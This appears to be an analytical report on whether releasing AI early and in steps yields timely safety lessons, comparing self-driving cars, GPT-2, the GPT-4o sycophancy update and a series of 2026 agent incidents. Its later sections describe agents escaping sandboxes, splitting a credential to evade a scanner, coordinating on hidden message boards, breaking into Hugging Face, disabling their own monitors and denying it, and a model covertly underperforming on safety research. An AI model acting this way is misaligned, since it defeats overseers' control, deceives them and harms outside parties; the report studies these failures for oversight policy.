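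The department suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. It said the car was unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what happened, because officials had seen video only up to the first stop. A law firm that Cruise hired found that Cruise's staff had tried to show regulators the full video but had not told them about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars for a software update. General Motors gave up on the taxi business at the end of 2024.

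The incident was serious but recoverable, and engineers had a repair ready within weeks. The larger problem was that regulators at first saw only part of what had happened. The suspension that followed ended all use of Cruise's cars, so nobody could learn anything more from them. By then Cruise had reported about 5 million driverless miles. Even with no deaths, that distance could show only that its cars killed people at less than 55 times the human rate, so regulators had to rely heavily on what the company told them.

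Waymo kept its permits and continued expanding to new cities. By September 2025, its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covering the first 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Waymo later put the reduction at roughly 90%. But 127 million miles is still too few to establish the death rate. Even no deaths over that distance would show only that the rate was below about twice that of human drivers.

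So much driving also exposed a failure that earlier tests had not removed. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, several of them after the company had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software that December. No child had been hurt, so this was trial and error much as Wildavsky described it. The mistakes were small and visible, and the company could correct them, although its first fix didn't work.

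Two companies are too few to show that Waymo did better because it expanded more patiently. It may have had better technology. But the comparison does show that disclosure matters a great deal, since Cruise lost its taxi service by concealing one detail of an incident it could otherwise have survived.

Much of what made this possible for self-driving cars is missing for AI systems in general. Companies have had to report serious crashes involving automated cars to the federal government since 2021, and those crashes can be compared with the number of miles driven. A car can injure only the people near it, and state officials can take a whole fleet off the road in a day. Developers who release AI models early and in steps make an argument much like RAND's, but they have no benchmark like the average human driver to show that an early release is already an improvement.

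## Does releasing AI early and often teach low-stakes lessons?

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, which means releasing successive AI systems early and in steps so that developers and society learn from use. This policy is close to the trial and error that Wildavsky recommended. In the formula for N, early release raises monthly use, u, and can raise the share of incidents seen, d, because outsiders can notice faults. If the policy works as OpenAI hopes, the world could get plenty of warnings without slowing AI.

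### From GPT-2 to long-horizon models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. The company explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam. It called the decision an experiment. In May it announced a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions one at a time so that people could study the effects of each.

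| Stage in 2019 | Parameters (numbers set in training) | Share of the full model | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, who asked people how believable they found GPT-2's text. The full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing the full model. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

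OpenAI therefore found no warning incidents during the nine months of staged release. Much of what it learned came from research partners, some of whom had the full model before the public did. For example, a group at the Middlebury Institute adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. This laboratory demonstration would have been possible without any public release.

OpenAI's original purpose in staging the release was to gain time. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to use that time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to large language models. OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), likewise presents the gaps between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits.

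By 2022 OpenAI put more weight on learning from use. It had been giving developers and researchers access to GPT-3 since June 2020, and it argued in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that deployment had taught it far more than research alone could have. It still started small, with private trials, limits on each customer's usage, and reviews of what customers planned to build.

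In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI extended the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wanted to release weaker versions first so that developers would have more than one chance to get AGI right. People could then work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gave the fullest defence of releasing AI early and often. It argued that if AGI arrives in a sudden jump, developers can only practise for it by treating weak systems with disproportionate caution. If AGI arrives through a series of gradually more useful systems, the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI said it had moved from the first view to the second. In July 2026 it wrote that its experience with a model built for very long tasks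 had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

These documents make three claims: use reveals faults that tests miss, society adapts to AI by using it, and mistakes do less harm while systems are weak. Each could be true without the others.

### Does use reveal what tests miss?

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports this claim. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and people writing malicious software with Codex, its programming model. It caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, many in ways it had not expected or not expected to be common. Some were advertising dubious medical products, and others were acting out racist fantasies.

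Experience with how people used GPT-3 also led OpenAI to rethink a safeguard. Earlier influence campaigns had relied on people writing long texts, so OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's outputs. A pilot study then found that the cap had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the bigger danger.

These findings cover only the misuse OpenAI detected, which may differ from the misuse that took place, because medical spammers are probably easier to catch than a competent intelligence service. OpenAI also published no rates, although it said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents.

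The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a clearer example of a fault that got past testing. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had made five major updates to it in about a year. The new one used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

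The update had looked good in OpenAI's automated tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, where a small group gets the new version and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The partial fix therefore came about three days after the rollout began, and the full fix after about five.

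A smaller release would have been enough for people to find the fault. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but by the formula a failure this common shows up after little use. A few testers had already sensed it. Users in the A/B test had encountered it too, but OpenAI was measuring whether they liked the model. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation which found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, and that the company overruled them after tests showed that users kept coming back.

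So the full release probably added more pressure to fix the fault than knowledge of it. Running the same tests for longer would not have helped either, since none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

### The long-horizon model

The third case, from 2026, involved no public release. OpenAI had built a model that could work alone for very long periods and had used it to disprove a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company's own staff began using the model, it often kept looking for a way around barriers, whereas earlier models usually stopped.

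In one internal test, the model was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but under the public contest's rules, entrants were to submit through GitHub. After an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and posted its result to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential to retrieve other systems' private solutions. It split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so that the scanner never detected the whole credential.

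OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session, because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. When staff replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity.

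OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. That is encouraging, but OpenAI gave no count of runs or failures, so outsiders can't estimate the failure rate before or after the new safeguards. Those safeguards covered staff use of this model. In the same month as the post, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test.

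The case is good evidence for monitored steps but poor evidence for public release, because OpenAI learned all this from a small group of users it was watching closely. In the formula's terms, a high d made up for a low u. Public release might have revealed other faults, but it would also have given many more people a model that could break out of its sandbox.

The incident also spread outside the company, even though the model was in internal use. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

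### Does society adapt by using AI?

Other developers adapted fastest to GPT-2. OpenAI reported that by August 2019, Hugging Face and a joint team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted staged releases. More than five groups had also told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he would publish his copy in deliberate defiance. Withholding a model gives society time to adapt only until competitors or hobbyists release their own version.

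Users adapt too, in ways that can create new dangers. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the sycophancy episode was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. A flattering model does more damage to people who have come to rely on it, so wider use changed the hazard as well as revealing it.

Courts and governments moved much more slowly than OpenAI's engineers. The lawsuits in this table concern GPT-4o in general, not only the version that OpenAI withdrew.

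| Response | Date | Time since the April 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI changes the model's instructions | 27 April 2025 | 3 days |
| OpenAI finishes restoring the old version | 29 April 2025 | 5 days |
| The parents of Adam Raine, 16, sue over his death | 26 August 2025 | 4 months |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | almost 10 months |
| Florida becomes the first US state to sue | 1 June 2026 | 13 months |

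IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that at least 18 related cases were before California's courts by June 2026. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) put the number of states with lawsuits at eight by the end of October. These lawsuits are a kind of adaptation that came from use. But AISI was already publishing test results for GPT-5.6 Sol the month after Florida sued.

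Frequent replacement also gives a developer an easy answer to complaints. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that when the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, sued over his accidental overdose, OpenAI replied that he had used a version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. That may be a fair point about the current product, but it does little to show whether the company has corrected whatever led to the old version's advice.

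### How low are the stakes?

The stakes were low with GPT-2, as far as anyone knows, but that is harder to say of GPT-4o. The Decoder reports that the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Fortune (2025) reports that lawyers filed seven lawsuits in November 2025, four of them over suicides, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings.

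OpenAI contests such claims, and none of these accounts reports that a court has found the chatbot responsible for a death. Some people might also turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, so a count of crises among users doesn't show how many the chatbot caused.

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT in September 2024, seven months before the faulty update. Sam Nelson's parents object to advice he received on 31 May 2025, a month after OpenAI withdrew the update. If the families are right, the update made an existing fault worse, and the five-day reversal removed only the worst of that fault.

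The Raine case also suggests that a company can record a failure without learning from it. Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, describes the parents' claim that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in their son's conversations for self-harm content. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. By their account, the company had records of the incidents for months, but people who could change the model saw almost none of them.

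Weak systems can still do a lot of harm if enough people use them. If one user in a million were seriously harmed each week, 500 million weekly users would mean 500 cases a week. OpenAI's claim about low stakes is reasonable if it means that society can survive and correct the mistakes, but much less reasonable as a description of the harm an early release can do to its users.

### The dispute over GPT-2

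Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, helped write both the 2019 announcement of GPT-2 and the 2022 post on misuse. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI presented its caution over GPT-2 as a product of the old belief in a sudden jump to AGI. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage accused the company of rewriting history, replying that nobody's reasoning had depended on that belief and that releasing the model in steps was an early case of iterative deployment.

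The documents from 2019 mostly support him. OpenAI said it was holding GPT-2 back because of spam, fake news and impersonation, and didn't mention a sudden arrival of AGI. However, the February announcement included no plan to release the larger versions in stages, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review describes the staged release announced in May as a change of position.

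Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought the statement implied that concerns were alarmist, and that a company should keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI could answer that it recommended acting before risks fully materialise in the same statement. But the way it discussed GPT-2 does encourage his reading. The caution may have been right even though nothing bad happened, just as insurance can be worth buying in a year without a fire.

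The blogger thezvi similarly argues, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, that OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps to test whether it was harmless while OpenAI could still turn it off. That is only partly right. OpenAI could decide not to publish the next size, but it published the weights (the model's parameters) at every stage, so anyone could keep a copy that OpenAI couldn't take back.

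### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day because it ran the model on its own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that option. Thezvi therefore distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment, and thinks a developer can release closed models far more aggressively because it has better remedies if something goes wrong.

A developer may also lose control of a model earlier than it intends. In 2022 the company Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before publishing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper says that research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. After a leak, people keep using the model but nobody can monitor that use centrally, so incidents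 continue while the share that gets noticed probably falls.

Open release has some advantages. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 partly to help people detect text written by it, and outsiders can examine open weights without asking permission. In 2025 OpenAI accepted that anyone considering releasing a highly capable model's weights should first consider how a malicious person could modify the model.

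### Who agreed to the experiment?

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry would be allowed to do it. He overstates the contrast with other industries, since California let Waymo and Cruise test self-driving cars among people who had not agreed to take part. But those companies needed permits, which officials could suspend.

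After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before its general release. These volunteers know that they are testing something, but they are probably more confident with the technology than most users, so they may miss the failures that harm people in distress.

Users also can't consent for other people. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. His family alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the lawsuit over his death proceed alongside a separate one over his mother's.

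Critics also doubt OpenAI's motives. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, described the 2025 statement as marketing and an excuse to release products before making sure they were safe. The plaintiffs in the GPT-4o cases allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch a day before Google's rival model.

A company can learn lessons from a product it released for profit. In 2022 OpenAI argued that safety and sales often go together, noting that its customers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow people's intentions. It also warned that what suits a user may not suit society. With the GPT-4o update, ratings and repeat visits favoured the model that was worse for people, and OpenAI followed the ratings. The profit motive probably does most harm by making developers discount warnings that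 conflict with signs of commercial success.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests having a neutral board choose who gets early access to a model, which would help with both problems. The board could choose people whom the developer might overlook, which would widen the range of uses, and testers could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. Early users would still face some risk, but there would be fewer of them, and outsiders would see more of what went wrong.

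### When the stakes rise

OpenAI's argument weakens as models become more capable, because a growing share of failures may be irreversible. OpenAI has accepted this since 2023, when it said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. In 2025 it added that it might limit riskier systems to trusted users or controlled settings, or release only the tools and technologies an AI had developed.

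Thezvi agrees that releasing models is helpful for now, with proper precautions, but says iterative deployment is good only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". He expects some safety methods to fail abruptly at higher capability, perhaps just when failure becomes much more dangerous. Lessons from less capable models would then be a poor guide.

By late 2026 OpenAI had moved some way towards this view. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate precautions for sandboxed research, internal use and external release. Later that month the company published an essay proposing shared industry standards that would require developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor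 the models. If developers adopted these standards, whoever wanted to go ahead would bear the burden of proof, roughly as Brundage wanted.

### Small steps can still be fast

Iterative deployment limits how much AI improves between releases, but not how fast it improves overall. Suppose AI advances by 12 points a year on some scale of ability. A developer that releases one model a year gives the public a jump of 12 points and no experience of the levels in between. At the same rate of progress, a developer that releases one model a month gives the public some experience at every point, but only a month at each.

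Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the method works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could always do this, since some new systems may differ greatly from earlier ones. The GPT-4o update shows that even a small technical change can make a large difference to users. OpenAI had thought the update too subtle to announce, but later concluded that no launch is "small".

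Smaller steps make each release easier to learn from, if there is time to act on the lessons. The hypothetical model that fails once in 10 million runs could have either a two-month public release or six months of monitored use by a smaller group. As before, people need six weeks to turn an incident into a better safeguard.

| | Early public release | Monitored limited use |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per month | 10 million | 1 million |
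| Time at the level | 2 months | 6 months |
| Share of incidents seen | Half | All |
| Chance of a warning | 63% | 45% |
| Chance of a warning in time to act | 22% | 36% |

The public release is more likely to bring a warning, but the limited one is more likely to bring it in time. If the fix takes only a week, the public release is also more likely to bring the warning in time, with a chance of nearly 60% against 44%. So early release is most useful for faults that a developer can correct in days, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, and much less useful for faults that need a new training method or a new law.

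Frequent release may also speed up the whole industry. Thezvi argues that ChatGPT's main effect was to set off a race, drawing money and attention to AI and helping turn OpenAI into a product company. Competitors can also learn from a released model, and when some developers routinely release models as soon as they are ready, others feel pressure to do the same. OpenAI itself said in 2023 that a slower transition to very powerful AI would be easier to make safe, and that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical points.

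Even a modest acceleration can remove most of the time people have to learn from incidents. If early releases make progress 25% faster, a capability level that would have lasted about eight weeks lasts 6.4. The chance of a warning during that level falls only from 63% to 55%. But if people take six weeks to respond, they can act in time only on incidents from the level's first three days, instead of its first two weeks. The chance of a warning that early falls from 22% to 5%.

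## Did the incidents of 2026 teach their lessons in time?

The last example assumed that people need six weeks to turn an incident into a better safeguard. In 2026 OpenAI once took about that long. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed that AI agents had built a message board inside the company's systems and were getting onto the internet without permission. The first fix came about 40 days later, on 5 July. It worked for about two days, and within a week agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

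### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, many of which have no direct internet access, but the agents could all download software from one shared internal store. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store on 12 May, asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own. By 26 May, partly by swapping tips, agents had found a flaw in the store that let them reach the internet through it.

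Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses how many signs OpenAI missed or didn't act on. The company's staff had four good chances to see what was happening.

| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | The message board and forbidden internet access | Nothing that stopped either |
| 27 June | An alert led them to the board and to a hacking test whose agents were using it | Decided that the test could continue |
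| 5 July | The store had crashed, and agents had administrator access to it | Rebuilt the store, withdrew a shared credential and restarted tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the test within six hours |

The rebuilt store went online early on 6 July, and less than 47 hours later agents were back on the internet. The people in charge of incident response hadn't known about the message board or grasped why it mattered, so the repair addressed the break-in but not the agents' habit of working together.

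OpenAI had also trained one of its internal models while the first board and the route to the internet were both open. On 8 July, agents running that model started a new board, this time writing their messages as folder names. Missing an incident can therefore do harm beyond the lost lesson, because if an agent breaks the rules during training and still earns its reward, the model becomes more likely to break them again.

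Between 10 and 13 July, agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and combined them with flaws in the company's software. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Dubach, drawing on Hugging Face's timeline, counts 17,613 actions in the campaign before the company cut off access on 13 July.

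Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack almost by accident. The alert on 19 July concerned separate break-ins to OpenAI's infrastructure. While dealing with those, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. The company could have taken much longer to make the connection if the agents had not broken into its systems that weekend.

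### What the investigators learned

OpenAI let three outside investigators study the agents' behaviour. Over six days at the company's offices, they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Two of them work for METR, which took no payment, and the third for Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

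The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a given flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had trained the main model to be unusually persistent, so its agents kept looking for other ways to pass.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate any flag without breaking into anything. They didn't submit the flags because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without involving Hugging Face.

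OpenAI's report describes agents searching online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The two accounts suggest different remedies. A developer could keep answers out of reach if the agents wanted answers, but if they wanted to fool the scorer, any training task or automatically scored test might provoke the same behaviour.

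OpenAI found its best clue to the cause when staff reviewed old training runs. Agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for forbidden tools as training went on, and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply. One agent, which had to recreate a program it wasn't allowed to see, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. The review went much further than retraining a model until bad behaviour becomes rare, because it identified something that taught the behaviour.

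But nobody outside the company has checked that explanation. Wijk and colleagues had agreed to a study that excluded the incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies, so they couldn't say why the warnings of May and June went unheeded. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They say they disclosed any important removals, and admit that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

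METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, which would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so a stronger model could be in use before the investigation is finished.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and cut its research agents off from the software store. By 25 July it had stopped all use and training of the model that drove the attack. Its automatic monitors of agents' written reasoning had mostly covered internal programming work, and it then extended them to training and testing. Staff should now hear about a suspicious case within 30 minutes, and if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have alerted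 its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

JFrog, which makes the store's software, worked with OpenAI to confirm that its repairs closed the flaws. So the incident quickly led to improvements, though some of them didn't need an incident. After OpenAI described the whole-sequence monitor it had built for its long-horizon model, Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that he was surprised one wasn't already in place, because such monitoring should be standard.

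### Other incidents of 2026

After the attack, OpenAI set up a public page for cases in which its models had done something nobody authorised. The page listed 19 cases by mid-October, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June, and the company took months to discover or disclose them.

In one case, on 26 June, an agent paid for something during a test with money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found on the internet. In its written reasoning, it questioned whether this was ethical, then decided that the owner had effectively abandoned the money. Another agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The model grading its work marked some of the resulting answers correct. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public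 Files* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent reached non-public files on a health insurance statistics portal, though no patient records were found among them.

Outsiders discovered some cases before OpenAI disclosed them. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers traced OpenAI's agents to a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher, where the agents had made almost 30 edits to leave one another links. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) revealed that OpenAI had already known for weeks that agents were using a German wiki as a message board.

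Other companies had incidents too. At Meta, an employee asked an AI agent to look at a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted a reply without permission. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that someone followed the advice in the reply, which exposed user data to unauthorised staff for over two hours. Meta says nobody mishandled the data.

New kinds of failure appeared in the autumn. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two cases in OpenAI's internal programming work. On 3 October, an agent that had been told not to send workplace messages switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then denied doing so.

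In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had been quietly doing worse work on safety research than on other tasks (thezvi, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*). Staff noticed it abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. On matched programming tasks they then gave it, it met about 16% of the hidden criteria when the task was described as improving AI's abilities and 10% when it was described as safety research. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, suspects that the model treats safety research tasks as dubious and underperforms on them instead of openly refusing.

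| Incident | Setting | Happened | Developer noticed | Public learned | First change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system | Test | January | August | September | Anthropic searches far more transcripts |
| Agent's advice exposes user data at Meta | Internal use | March | Within hours | March | Meta reviews its security |
| Claude models break into three organisations | Tests | From April | July | 30 July | Anthropic adds a test for such situations |
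| OpenAI agents build a message board and reach the internet | Training and tests | From 12 May | Around 26 May | August | OpenAI rebuilds the software store, 5–6 July |
| OpenAI agents leave messages on public wikis | Training or tests | May to July | By August | September | OpenAI publishes a framework for reporting |
| OpenAI agent enters Australian Medicare portal | Training or test | June | By September | September | OpenAI blocks live internet access |
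| OpenAI agent takes hospital bed data | Training or test | June | August or September | October | The same |
| OpenAI agent spends a stranger's cryptocurrency | Test | 26 June | September | October | The same |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Tests | 8–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | OpenAI stops the test |
| OpenAI model gains forbidden internet access | Training | 20 September | Within days | By 25 September | OpenAI pauses most training and testing |
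| OpenAI agents disable their monitors | Internal use | 3 and 6 October | By 20 October | 20 October | None announced with the report |
| GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research | Internal use | Autumn | By November | November | OpenAI builds a test for it |

### Where the warnings came from

Nine of these twelve incidents happened in training or tests, and three happened during companies' internal use. AISI's July runs, in which models took unsanctioned action on the live internet, were also tests. None of them required a model to spend time in public release. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, and 80,000 Hours points out that the public didn't know it existed.

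The pattern began before the summer. By May, METR had catalogued 44 incidents in which agents knowingly overstepped their instructions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, which normally come out with the models they describe, so those incidents must have happened before general release. METR thinks most of the cases it drew from public documents occurred in real use, which suggests that a company's own staff can expose a model to plenty of realistic use.

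Tests produce more of these failures partly because developers remove the safeguards on purpose. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often its models try to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and tools. At that ratio, a fault that appears once in 1,000 test runs would appear less than once in 100,000 runs of the product. ChatGPT completes that many runs quickly, but few customers leave an agent working for days on an impossible hacking task.

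Public products are also missing from the table partly because their incidents are less visible. A developer keeps complete records of its tests, but a customer whose agent misbehaves may never find out, or may prefer to keep quiet about it.

Public availability does matter for misuse. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a September report to Spain's data protection agency, in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* relays a security consultant's unverified claim that agents broke into an unnamed company and encrypted its files within 14 minutes. The number of people with access to a capable model is probably a large part of u for crimes like these. The relevant u in 2026 for agents that exceed their instructions was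 the amount of testing, training and internal use.

This weakens one form of the argument for slowing down. Longer public release would have added little to the year's warnings about disobedient agents, because there were already many. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test, and more than 50 had found the new board within a few hours of the first message. People had too little time to notice the incidents and respond.

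### Response lags and time at the frontier

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that from February 2024 to June 2026 the median model stayed at the top of its capabilities index for about seven weeks. This may be too short a measure of time at the frontier, because a new leader can be only slightly better than the old one and fail in the same ways. The length of task that models can complete is closer to the definition of a capability level used here, and in later readings it doubled about every four months. Progress may have sped up since then. Business Standard reports that METR found Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

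Six incidents have dates precise enough to compare with these figures. If an incident is equally likely on any day of a level that lasts T days, and the first change comes L days after the incident, the chance that the change comes before the next level is 1 − L/T, or zero if L is longer than T. The table gives that chance for the two measures of time at the frontier, and for a slowdown that doubles the second measure to eight months. Where only the month of an incident or change is known, L is calculated from the middle of that month.

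| Incident | Days to first change (L) | Level lasts 7 weeks | Level lasts 4 months | Level lasts 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model gains internet access, September | at most 5 | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| Hugging Face | 11 | 78% | 91% | 95% |
| First message board | 54 | 0% | 56% | 78% |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | about 81 | 0% | 34% | 67% |
| Three organisations, from April | about 106 | 0% | 13% | 56% |
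| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | about 212 | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Expected number in time, out of 6 | | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

Given these lags, if progress had been half as fast, the lessons from about one more incident in six would have come in time, with no increase in the number of incidents. This calculation assumes the lags would stay the same, but developers with more time might search their records sooner, or feel less urgency and search later.

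The actual outcome is close to the seven-week column. In four of the six cases, a stronger or more persistent model was already in use when the developer made its first change. Anthropic had built Mythos 5 by the time it noticed the break-ins of January and April. By 26 June, nine days before it repaired the software store, OpenAI was testing the model that would later attack Hugging Face. It discovered the wallet incident in September, after its staff had begun working with GPT-6 Astra. However, the limits on internet access it had imposed since July for other reasons should have helped prevent a repeat.

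The two exceptions are the Hugging Face incident in July and the September incident. OpenAI stopped the July test about six weeks before it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and it paused most training in September, well before it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Even the Hugging Face exception is debatable, because by 19 July agents running another model in Astra's family were already breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure, using keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind.

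The lags between incidents and their discovery seem to have shortened, from seven months for the January break-in to a few days in September. Some of that change is probably real, since OpenAI now monitors training and tests that it didn't monitor before. But a record compiled in December includes a September incident only if somebody noticed it within three months. Any autumn incident that takes seven months to find is still missing, so the recent lags look shorter than they are.

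### Did the lessons carry over?

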